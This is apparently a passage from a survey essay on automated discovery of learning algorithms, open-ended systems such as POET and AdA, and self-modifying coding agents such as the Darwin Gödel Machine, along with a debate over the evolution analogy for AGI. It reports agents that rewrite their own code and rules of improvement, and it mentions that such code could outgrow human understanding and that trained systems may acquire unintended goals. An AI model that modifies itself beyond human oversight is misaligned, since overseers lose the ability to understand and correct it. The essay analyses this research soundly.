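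He was right about who supplied most of the design, and the researchers could read the new loss functions and explain why they worked. But the number of bits measures how much the search specified, not how hard that was to find. The space held 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, possibilities, and the search found good ones after at most 50,000 mutations. Many human discoveries would also look small by this measure. Double DQN, a well-known improvement, changes only how DQN estimates the value of the next move.

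### DiscoRL: a neural network as the learning rule

A mathematical formula is easy to read but limits what a search can find. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network as the update rule instead. This rule, called LPG, was trained only in toy environments, but it could then train agents to play Atari games with some success. It had also learned to bootstrap, using later predictions to improve earlier ones, as temporal-difference learning does.

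DiscoRL, the system that Joel Lehman compared with human evolution, is a much larger version of this idea. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. Each agent is a neural network that outputs a policy and several predictions. Some predictions have a meaning that people chose, such as how much reward an action will bring. Others are lists of numbers with no preset meaning, so training can determine what they predict.

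The learning rule is a second network, the meta-network. It reads a short stretch of an agent's play, including the rewards and the agent's own predictions, and produces targets for the policy and the predictions. It works through the stretch from the end to the beginning, so a target for one moment can depend on what happened later. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. In simplified form, its loss is

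𝔼[*D*(π̂, π) + *D*(*ŷ*, *y*) + *D*(*ẑ*, *z*)] + extra terms

where π is the policy, *y* is the set of free predictions about the current situation, *z* is the set about each possible action, and a hat marks a target. *D* measures how far an output is from its target. The extra terms train the predictions whose meaning people fixed.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets teach the agents nothing useful. The outer algorithm improves it with a meta-gradient. If η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for an agent's weights and *J* for the agent's expected reward, the meta-gradient is approximately

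∇*J*(η) ≈ 𝔼[(∇θ with respect to η) × (∇*J* with respect to θ)]

The first factor is the effect of the rule on the agent's weights, and the second is the effect of that change on the agent's reward. Suppose that raising one weight of the meta-network by 0.01 would have left one of the agent's weights 0.02 higher after a few updates, and that each unit increase in the agent's weight adds 3 points of reward. Raising the meta-network's weight by 0.01 would then have added 0.06 points, so the outer algorithm raises it slightly.

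A large population of agents shares the meta-network, each playing in its own environment, and the outer algorithm combines what it learns from all of them. It replaces each agent after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for new agents as well as trained ones. When discovery ends, researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

Byrnes imagined a search in which each learner takes months to finish and the result shows only which of two designs did better. DiscoRL avoids most of that wait because its meta-gradient measures the rule's effect over a limited number of updates. Goldie and colleagues note that this short horizon biases the search, which might miss a change that helps an agent only much later in its lifetime.

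*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a detailed summary of the *Nature* article, reports that discovering a rule called Disco57 with 128 agents on 57 Atari games took 64 hours on 1,024 of Google's TPU processor cores. Agents trained with the rule averaged 13.86 on those games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, where 1 is the score of a human reference player. This was better than any published result from a rule designed by people.

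Disco57 also worked in environments not used to discover it. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with varying levels, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition for the complicated dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider range of 103 environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, and it reached human-level performance on the survival game Crafter.

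According to the same summary, people still designed the agents' architecture, the predictions with fixed meanings, the practice of moving outputs towards targets, and the method of calculating the meta-gradient. People also supplied the games and their scoring. But training determined all the weights of the meta-network, which hold far more than 104 bits even if many of them are redundant.

I think DiscoRL counts more against Byrnes's track record than the earlier searches do. An automated search found a new learning rule that did better than established ones on a standard test and was useful elsewhere. It is still far from the black box he imagined, in which nobody knows that reinforcement learning is happening, because its designers built it to be a reinforcement learning rule.

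### What is inside the discovered rule, and how far it transfers

Oh and colleagues found that some of the free predictions carry information about large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's choices will soon be. This finding explains part of what the rule does, but not how it turns thousands of such numbers into a good target.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the machinery of Disco103 an uninspected black box and examines one component, a memory that the rule keeps throughout an agent's training. In a simple game of catch, Luo multiplied every reward by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. Agents trained with the intact rule did well over the whole range, but when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents did well only with constants from 1 to 1,000. The memory evidently helps the rule work when rewards are very small.

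On a larger version of the game, agents scored 0.97 with the intact rule and 0.79 with the memory reset each time. Freezing the memory after 400 updates gave 0.95, so most of the benefit came from what the rule had stored early. This is relevant to Byrnes's doubts about splitting knowledge between two stores, because Disco103 keeps what an agent has learned partly in the agent's weights and partly in the rule's memory, and this works, at least on small tasks.

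Luo also tested whether agents could adapt when the game's controls were suddenly reversed. Disco103 seemed to recover faster than DQN, but the two methods stored different amounts of old experience. When they stored the same amount, DQN was slightly ahead. How well a method appears to learn continually may therefore depend on how quickly it discards outdated examples.

Tests outside the original laboratory have given mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated the discovery procedure on a small budget, using sixteen games whose rules came from random neural networks. The new rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, including six that people had designed, but DQN was still better on most of them.

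| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Higher scores are better, and each is an average over five agents. The comparison puts Disco103 at a disadvantage because its designers had trained large networks on screen images, while Gaspard used small networks that read the contents of the game's memory and gave them much less training. The scores show that a discovered rule can lose its advantage under different conditions, but they don't contradict the *Nature* results.

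*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 under a harder change of conditions, pairing its agents with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. When the researchers paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the pair did slightly worse than at the start, so the agent had not become better by itself. In the cooking game Overcooked, however, Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with a multi-agent form of PPO scored 2.99. This second result is encouraging because nothing in the original discovery process had prepared the rule for partners.

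Rules found by automated search have not yet replaced human-written ones in the area where they would matter most to this debate, which is improving language models with reinforcement learning. As Luo observes, developers there still rely on methods such as PPO and GRPO, which people wrote.

### When language models write the rules

Some researchers have derived a readable rule from an opaque one found by automated search. A method called LPO replaces one part of PPO, the penalty for changing a policy too much at once, with a small neural network. Its developers studied what the network had learned and wrote it down as a formula, which they called discovered policy optimisation.

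Goldie and colleagues tested whether a program could do this translation automatically, as part of a wider comparison of ways to find learning rules. The program did not work well for rules that keep a memory or take in many kinds of information, which are the rules people would most need help to understand. Copying a learned rule into another neural network sometimes improved its performance without requiring more experience, but the rule remained just as hard to read.

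Language models avoid this problem by writing the rule directly as code. A search guided by a language model also typically evaluates only tens of candidates, while one earlier search for a readable training rule evaluated 30,000. This matters in reinforcement learning, where testing a single candidate can mean training many agents.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, combined this approach with evolution. GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus supplied the mutations, either by rewriting one component of an existing rule or by combining two rules into a new one, and selection kept the rules that trained agents best. To encourage new ideas, the researchers banned several standard mechanisms, including temporal-difference learning. Testing each candidate meant training 25 agents, five on each of five tasks. One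 generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so a run of ten generations took nearly two weeks.

Only GPT-5.2 produced competitive rules. The better of its two finalists learns a model of its environment, uses the model to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. Sygkounas and colleagues compared both finalists with four established algorithms on ten tasks. At least one finalist beat all the established algorithms on three tasks, both tied with the best of them on two, and both lost to the best on five. On a task with a simulated swimmer, one finalist scored 248, against 95 for the best established algorithm, but on a walking task the best established algorithm scored nearly three times as much as the better finalist. These figures come from the best point in each training run, and performance under the new rules often fell before the run ended.

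People can read both rules because they are ordinary code, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as new combinations of existing mechanisms. Who designed them is less clear. The researchers set up the task and the selection process, but the language model wrote the candidates, drawing on extensive published human research. Byrnes's test assumes that the designer is either a programmer who understands the algorithm or a search that understands nothing. A language model that writes a learning algorithm and can also explain it fits neither description. If such models did most of the design, people might be able to read an AGI's learning algorithm even though no person had invented it.

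## Open-ended algorithms that generate environments and agents

The searches for learning rules all relied on tasks that people had chosen, such as Atari games. In natural evolution, new problems arose along with the organisms that could solve them. Researchers working on open-ended algorithms want a program that does this too and keeps producing new and learnable problems, solutions or agents indefinitely. Clune's proposal for generating environments depends on such a program, and several groups have built early versions.

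### What counts as open-ended

Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros made the case for this research in *Open-endedness*, a 2017 essay published by O'Reilly. They thought that machine learning researchers who dismissed evolutionary algorithms because other methods are better optimisers had missed the point. Evolution interests them because it produced all of nature in what amounts to a single run of a single algorithm, and it is still producing new forms of life after several billion years. Programs that imitate it usually find a solution or get stuck within a few days.

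Stanley and Lehman had already tried removing the goal. Their method, novelty search, ignores performance and selects whatever behaves differently from what came before. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that walked significantly better, on average, than robots bred for walking. But a robot can walk in only a limited number of interesting ways, so even this search runs out of discoveries. The essay argues that evolution avoids this because it creates new problems as well as new solutions. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and once they existed, giraffes could live by eating their leaves.

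Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Imagine an observer who watches a system produce one aircraft design after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting design number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

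- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, 𝔼[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Someone who has studied only the first ten designs will always find that some later designs are even harder to predict. But studying the first twenty would help them predict the fiftieth more accurately.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer knows the statistical pattern of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels may stay surprising, but it fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

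Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An engineering student might learn from the aircraft designs, while a mouse would learn nothing and an alien expert would find nothing new. The definition also allows for a time limit, so a system can be open-ended for a month and then stop being so. Taken literally, the learnability condition is very strict, because every extra example has to improve the prediction of every later one. Natural evolution may not meet it, since seeing another species of beetle might not help an observer predict the first whale.

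Open-ended systems can still be narrow. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from. They exclude language models trained on a fixed dataset, because an observer would eventually learn the patterns in the data and see nothing new.

### POET: obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

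Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe an algorithm that creates problems and solves them in the same run. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, and each solution is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

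POET starts with flat ground and one untrained network, then repeats four steps:

1. It picks courses on which the paired network scores at least 200 and makes slightly altered copies of them, for example with wider gaps.
2. It tries the parent course's network on each copy. A score below 50 means the copy is too hard and a score above 300 means it is too easy, so POET discards both kinds. It gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
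3. It trains each network on its own course, using evolution strategies with 512 noisy copies per step.
4. At regular intervals it tries the networks on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident network, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The population holds up to 20 courses, and when it is full, a new course replaces the oldest. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's trained network, so learned skills pass directly to the next generation, unlike in biological evolution.

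The fourth step matters because a skill learned on one course can be useful on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied its network to a course with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and after several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied this network back to the flat course. After further training, the upright walker scored 349 there, while the kneeling one reached 309 with the same amount of training.

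Wang and colleagues also tried to solve five of POET's hardest courses directly, training new networks on each course five times with the same evolution strategies. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the required 230. The walkers learned to go forward and stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

In a second comparison, each new network began on flat ground and moved through increasingly hard courses towards a target that POET had already solved. This gradual curriculum often worked for the easiest targets but fell well short on the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues ran POET without transfers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

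These comparisons favour POET in two ways. Every target came from the courses POET had managed to solve, and nobody could have told POET beforehand to solve a particular one. The curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the target's direct ancestors, which excludes the training on all its other branches. The experiments show that a branching search can solve environments that a direct curriculum fails to solve, but they don't show that it is the most efficient way to solve a problem chosen in advance.

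### Whether the inventions continue

The original POET could vary only a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with small evolving networks like those that drew the pictures in Picbreeder. Each network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Because the networks can grow, they can in theory describe any landscape.

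This meant the courses no longer had a standard set of features that POET could compare to decide which were new. Wang and colleagues instead compared how the courses rank the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and might come last on flat ground but first on a course with high stumps. A course that ranks the walkers in an unfamiliar order probably poses a new kind of challenge. On the old obstacle courses, this general measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to produce the same variety. A stricter rule for transfers separately reduced the computation by about 20%.

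The team measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced up to that point and that POET later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count kept rising through all 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000. That run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve and must be solved before they can produce offspring. They expect the count to level off eventually, because a simple walker can cross only a limited range of terrain. They think this limit comes from the obstacle-course world and that the algorithm is arguably unbounded. That claim is hard to test, because any experiment has to use a particular world.

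### A generated curriculum that produced a learner

POET produces specialists. Its networks have no memory, so once their weights are fixed they cannot learn from one attempt to the next. AdA, an adaptive agent that DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a more relevant case for a comparison with the evolution of the brain.

The agent AdA trained in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world. Hughes and colleagues write that XLand2 has 25 billion task variations, which differ in the layout of the world and the rules of the game. An automatic curriculum prioritized the tasks from which the agent could learn most at its current level. AdA used a large network with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning, and gradually learned to handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

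Like the lever-pulling networks, AdA learns during those tries with its weights fixed, but it has to explore a 3D world and discover how the objects in it behave. Hughes and colleagues describe its adaptation to new 3D tasks as human-level. That comparison covers short games in a simulated world, so it doesn't show how AdA would compare with people over months of learning.

AdA gives Ngo's forecast some support, since reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks produced a network that learns by itself. But people designed the network's memory, the training method and the space of possible tasks. The curriculum only selected tasks from that space, whereas in evolution new species create new environments for others, as trees did for giraffes.

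The novelty of AdA's abilities also began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the system would almost certainly no longer be open-ended with ten times as much computation. Larger networks and more tasks both widened the range of environments AdA could handle, so the researchers expect that making discoveries for longer would require both a richer world and a more capable agent.

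### Language models as judges of interesting tasks

Choosing what to learn next is harder in richer worlds. A robot can keep finding new, jittery ways of walking almost forever, and each counts as novel even though nobody would care about the difference. Measures of learning progress have a similar weakness, because an agent can make steady progress on an endless series of trivial tasks.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to help choose which tasks an agent trains on next. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the model predicts which others people would find interesting. If the agent can already pick up a red ball, for example, picking up a blue one is new but dull, while using the ball to hold a door open might be worth learning. OMNI combines these predictions with a measure of how fast the agent is learning. Its 2024 successor,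 OMNI-EPIC, also has a language model write the code for new environments and their rewards, so the designers don't need to list every kind of obstacle beforehand.

Hughes and colleagues see this as a way around the field's old problem of how to search an enormous space and regularly find things that people care about. Language models have learned human preferences from human text and can produce sensible variations on an existing idea, so they can take over both selection and mutation.

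Help from a language model makes the process less like natural evolution, which had no record of human interests to draw on. It also departs from Clune's hope of starting with simple ingredients, because a language model contains much of what people have already discovered. This is a sensible engineering trade-off, since it may avoid a vast amount of aimless search. But success with such a system would be weak evidence that a process as uninformed as natural selection could do the same with a practical amount of computation.

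### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can also change the design of an agent. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most useful changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement and tested each change instead.

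The system works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools and organises its work. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Starting from this agent, the system grows an archive of agents.

In each round, the algorithm picks a parent from the archive. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores and those with few working offspring, but every agent has some chance. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger test. An agent does not have to beat its parent to stay in the archive.

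Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The best agents had learned to edit files in smaller pieces, attempt a task several times, and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The team also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
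|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, so that the agent writing the changes never improved, the system still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-percentage-point gain on SWE-bench. Without the archive, almost the whole gain disappeared, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. The archive therefore seems to have mattered more than the agents' growing skill at modifying themselves. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

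The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the ten-point gap between the full system and the version without self-improvement amounts to five tasks. Three full runs on Polyglot gave consistent results, averaging 40.7%. But when the best of many agents is chosen on a small test, its score tends to overstate its ability. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

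SWE-bench has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had filtered so that every task should be solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That makes at least 82 of the 500 tasks faulty. Leading models had also seen some of the tasks in training.

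This makes the 50% score a poor measure of coding ability, but it affects the comparisons in the table less. The first and last agents used the same language model, so any memorized answers were available to both, although better tools may have made those answers easier to use. The improved scaffold also raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The gain was much smaller on Polyglot, where the agent developed on that benchmark raised the same model's score from 35.6% to 36.8%.

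*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a language model's weights from changes to the scaffold around it. It describes scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, but less stable. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold, and it cannot alter its rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents. A biological comparison might be a species that evolves better tools and work habits while its brain stays the same.

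### Successors that change the rules of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at rewriting itself. That is plausible for programming, but an agent that learns to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version designed for other kinds of task. This version combines the part of the agent that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program. The agent can rewrite both parts, so it can directly improve its method of improvement. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's branching archive.

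Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025, evaluates agents differently. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement by combining the results of all its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness, because an agent with a mediocre score of its own can still rate highly if its descendants do well.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, move away from biology on purpose. They argue that software agents can exchange tools and experience directly, so their evolution need not consist of separate branches. Their system selects two parents at a time and lets both learn from the pooled record of their code changes, failures and test results. It ranks possible parents by

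score = α × √novelty

where α is an agent's success rate and novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets its nearest neighbours solve. An agent with a 60% success rate and a novelty of 0.25 gets a score of 0.30. One that succeeds 50% of the time but has a novelty of 0.49 gets 0.35, so the search prefers it.

With about the same number of agents, this system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems switched to a stronger language model partway through, so the rise from their starting scores exaggerates what the search achieved. The difference between them is more informative because they used the same models on the same schedule. It fits Pope's explanation of human progress, because the gain came from sharing knowledge that would otherwise have stayed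 within separate lineages.

### How much of evolution's work these searches do

The systems automate different parts of what evolution did.

| System | What the search changes | What people fixed | Can the resulting agent learn with its weights unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Obstacle courses and the weights of small networks | The walker's body, the physics and the rules of selection | No |
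| AdA | The weights of a large network and its selection of tasks | The space of tasks, the network's design and the training method | Yes, because of its training on generated tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold around a language model | The language model, the benchmarks and the rules of the archive | Yes, but mainly because of the model's earlier training |

POET comes closest to evolution in how it creates problems, but it does not produce learners. An outer algorithm did produce a learner in AdA, though people designed the space its tasks came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles evolution in its branching family tree, but it relies on a language model whose intelligence came from earlier training rather than from the search.

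Mutations in the Darwin Gödel Machine are also far from blind, because a parent agent analyses its own failures and writes a change to fix them. Byrnes expected programmers to work this way, but here a language model does much of the engineering, and the archive of earlier agents limits the damage from its mistakes. This supports the forecast that automated systems will design parts of future AI systems, but gives weaker support to the idea that they will do so by anything like natural selection.

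There is little evidence about how long the newer systems would keep producing innovations. An 80-round run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. A score on a fixed benchmark cannot rise above 100%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET's obstacle courses do.

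People can still follow how the search changes these agents, because every change is ordinary code and the archive records its origin. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could eventually make the code too complicated to understand. Under the definition Hughes and colleagues propose, the system would then stop being open-ended for human observers, because they could no longer learn from what it produced.

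## Whether the critics attacked the analogy its defenders hold

Some research of this kind already existed in March 2021, when Byrnes published *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. One commenter called the essay "strawmanish", meaning that it attacked a weaker version of the opposing position than the real one, and complained that it ignored this research. Whether Byrnes did this doesn't settle whether his forecast is right.

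### The charge against Byrnes

The commenter listed omissions, including Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", Clune's programme for AI-generating algorithms, Jürgen Schmidhuber's work and AutoML-Zero. The commenter also raised AlphaStar, Byrnes's own example of a learning algorithm that people had written almost entirely by hand. AlphaStar's developers had trained a league of agents against one another, and the commenter asked whether Byrnes would dismiss the evolution of whole populations of agents as adjusting a few readable settings.

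Byrnes's essay briefly answers the objection that machines can already learn learning algorithms. He wrote that he was no expert, but that the work he had seen only adjusted parts of algorithms that people had designed. He allowed that there might be exceptions, but knew of none that had produced leading results. The commenter had found a real gap, because AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and was an obvious exception to examine. But AutoML-Zero is evidence about how likely the forecast is to come true, so omitting it doesn't mean Byrnes misdescribed what the other side believes.

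Byrnes replied that he had written the essay in response to an idea he had heard, that developers might build an AGI without knowing that it works by reinforcement learning and tree search. To explain what it would mean for a search to do most of the design, he described an image classifier that recognises a tench, a freshwater fish. The network multiplies the pixels by a giant table of numbers, repeats similar steps and gets the right answer, but Byrnes cannot tell from the steps why they work. He contrasted this with the loss functions that Co-Reyes and Miao's search had found, which the researchers could write down and explain.

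Byrnes took the "Bitter Lesson" to support his own view. In discussing it, he asked whether the commenter thought *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, was a step in the wrong direction. He thought most researchers would call it a clear example of progress.

His reply didn't discuss AutoML-Zero, Schmidhuber or Clune, so it left part of the complaint unanswered. He also didn't say who he had heard the criticised idea from, which makes it harder to compare his wording with a defender's.

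### Criticising a vague idea

Another commenter disliked the word "strawmanish" because the analogy between reinforcement learning and evolution was a vague idea that people often left implicit or put in idiosyncratic ways. The word might be fair, the commenter wrote, if the analogy were a standard principle of machine learning. As it was, a critic had to work out and explain the mainstream view before criticising it. The commenter thought this most important when an idea's defenders had no solid statement of it themselves.

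The commenter then asked for a summary of the analogy that was not a straw man. Clune's paper was a candidate, but opinions of it seemed mixed and the term "AI-GA" hadn't caught on. A later comment linked to further reading but gave no summary.

This is a good defence of writing such an essay, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result, because whoever first writes down a vague idea also decides where its weak points will be. To guard against this, Byrnes split the forecast into three ingredients, so readers could check which they accepted. He also got critical comments on a draft from Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI.

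Ngo commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay that the argument was tied too closely to the networks of the day, and Byrnes later apologised for not having replied at the time. Ngo agreed that an AGI unable to edit its own weights was far-fetched, but he didn't think the analogy required one. In the published essay, Byrnes still assumed a design like GPT-3's when he discussed systems that start with knowledge and add to it, so new knowledge had to go into the network's temporary activity. He stated this assumption, but Ngo, who defended the analogy, had already told him that he expected something else.

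The mixed reception of Clune's paper is also a poor reason to leave it out, because the strongest version of a position may be one that few people have adopted. Addressing the paper would have given Byrnes a named opponent with a detailed argument, including a history of computer vision that his essay needed to answer.

### What people want from the analogy

Rohin Shah told Byrnes that he liked the evolution analogy but that the scenario in the essay did not represent his beliefs about AGI. He expected people to understand the learning algorithms they write, such as PPO, but not the abilities that emerge from training, such as GPT-3's few-shot learning. Shah suspected that much of the disagreement came from the term "learning algorithm", which for him included the ability to learn from books or by imitating others.

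Another commenter made the same point more sharply, saying that if Byrnes counted only algorithms that humans understand, it was unsurprising that humans had designed them all. Byrnes replied that he had cut a discussion of GPT-3 from an earlier version because the essay was so long, and he put back a short note.

Shah later said he had mostly been ignoring whether evolution is a good analogy, and that to discuss it he would want to know what specifically people use it for. He thought it was a good analogy for how a trained system can acquire unintended goals, but a bad one for how people will make AGI if the analogy means that they will literally use natural selection.

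Byrnes answered that his essay was about how people will make AGI, but he and Shah were rejecting different things, even though the answer sounds like agreement. Shah rejected natural selection in the literal sense, while Byrnes rejected any automated search that does most of the design, including gradient descent. Shah, a sympathetic reader, had added after a long discussion that he was still not very clear about what Byrnes meant, so the essay probably did not define its target as clearly as Byrnes intended.

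### Whether evolution is only an example

A commenter on the 2026 essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* made a related complaint. The commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought it unfair to call anything "the evolution argument", and said the real argument doesn't mention evolution. In the commenter's version, training adjusts a huge number of weights until a network scores well, but nobody can tell from a good score how the network achieves it. Nobody can therefore make strong predictions about what the network will do in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. The commenter considered evolution one piece of evidence for this, and perhaps the central example.

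The commenter admitted not having checked how Yudkowsky and others phrase the argument and offered to withdraw the accusation if they use the essay's terminology. The commenter's version has some support. The red doors example has nothing to do with evolution, and Robin Hanson's paraphrase of Yudkowsky and Soares's book covers trained minds as well as evolved ones.

However, the general argument's conclusion is only that people can't predict much. Concluding that an AI's goals will probably be bad requires evidence about how such processes usually turn out, and people often use evolution as that evidence. The essay objects to people who present evolution as an accurate guide to AI training but treat it as a vivid metaphor once someone points out a flaw.

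In another online exchange, a defender of the comparison separated two uses of it. The first is to infer directly from humans' failure to pursue genetic fitness that AI systems will have the wrong goals. The second is to use evolution as an "intuition pump" that draws attention to features of AI training that make wrong goals more likely. The defender thought the direct inference weak and guessed that most people, including Soares, meant the intuition pump. On this view, once people have noticed those features, they can forget about evolution and think about AI directly. A critic replied that lessons carry over only between processes with enough causes in common, and that calling both "optimization" doesn't establish this.

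### A test of fairness

These complaints suggest a three-part test. The critic should attack a version of the analogy that someone actually holds, answer it in its strongest form, and address how that person uses it. A criticism can pass this test and still be wrong about AI.

The test applies equally to defenders when they describe their critics.

| Criticism or reply | Does someone hold the position it attacks? | Does it answer the strongest form? | Does it address the intended use? |
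|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2021 | Yes, including people in the discussion | Partly; it leaves out Clune and AutoML-Zero | Yes, if the use is to forecast how people will build AGI |
| Pope, 2022 | Yes | Partly; the general argument about training remains | Yes, if evolution is evidence about goals; less so if it is an intuition pump |
| Pope, 2023 | Yes, Soares | Partly; Soares also has reasons that don't depend on evolution | Yes |
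| *The Evolution Argument Sucks* | Yes | Partly; one objection depends on loose wording | Yes, both as evidence and as a way to explain AI |
| The "strawmanish" complaint about Byrnes | Only partly; he expected automated searches to help build AGI | No; it doesn't mention his three ingredients | No; it treats a forecast as a criticism of a research method |
| The complaint that evolution is only an example | Partly; the essay does attack an inference from evolution | Partly; the essay had already accepted a weaker conclusion | Yes |
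| Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Pope, 2023 | Partly | Partly; one of his objections meets Pope's main claim | Often not |

Byrnes passes the first part of the test because two people in the same discussion defended the plausibility of what he attacked. One had described a scenario in which simulated evolution produces AGI. The other thought a fully automated approach would need far more computation than people had once hoped, but did not rule it out. Byrnes also limited his criticism to one use of the analogy. He told a commenter that his essay did not claim that nobody needs to worry about AI safety, and that he was already drafting an article on "why we're doomed".

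The "strawmanish" complaint described the essay as a criticism of using evolution in machine learning. Byrnes accepted some responsibility for this reading, saying he might have suggested by his tone that automated searches were unimpressive or unimportant.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, but it treats its opponents fairly by restating the argument without goals and criticising that improved version, in which natural selection is a counterpart of the loss function used in training. Its objection about genes is less generous. The essay attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book the claim that genes have the "goal" of making as many copies of a molecule as possible. It replies that an animal could carry extra copies of its genome in every cell with almost no downside, but that natural selection doesn't favour this because the trait, not the molecule, has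 to spread.

This is a sound point about biology, but a defender can replace "genes" with "traits". One commenter did so, arguing that people evolved habits that tended to reproduce their traits in ancestral conditions, yet they care about many other things. The objection therefore applies to the book's wording but not to the strongest form of its argument.

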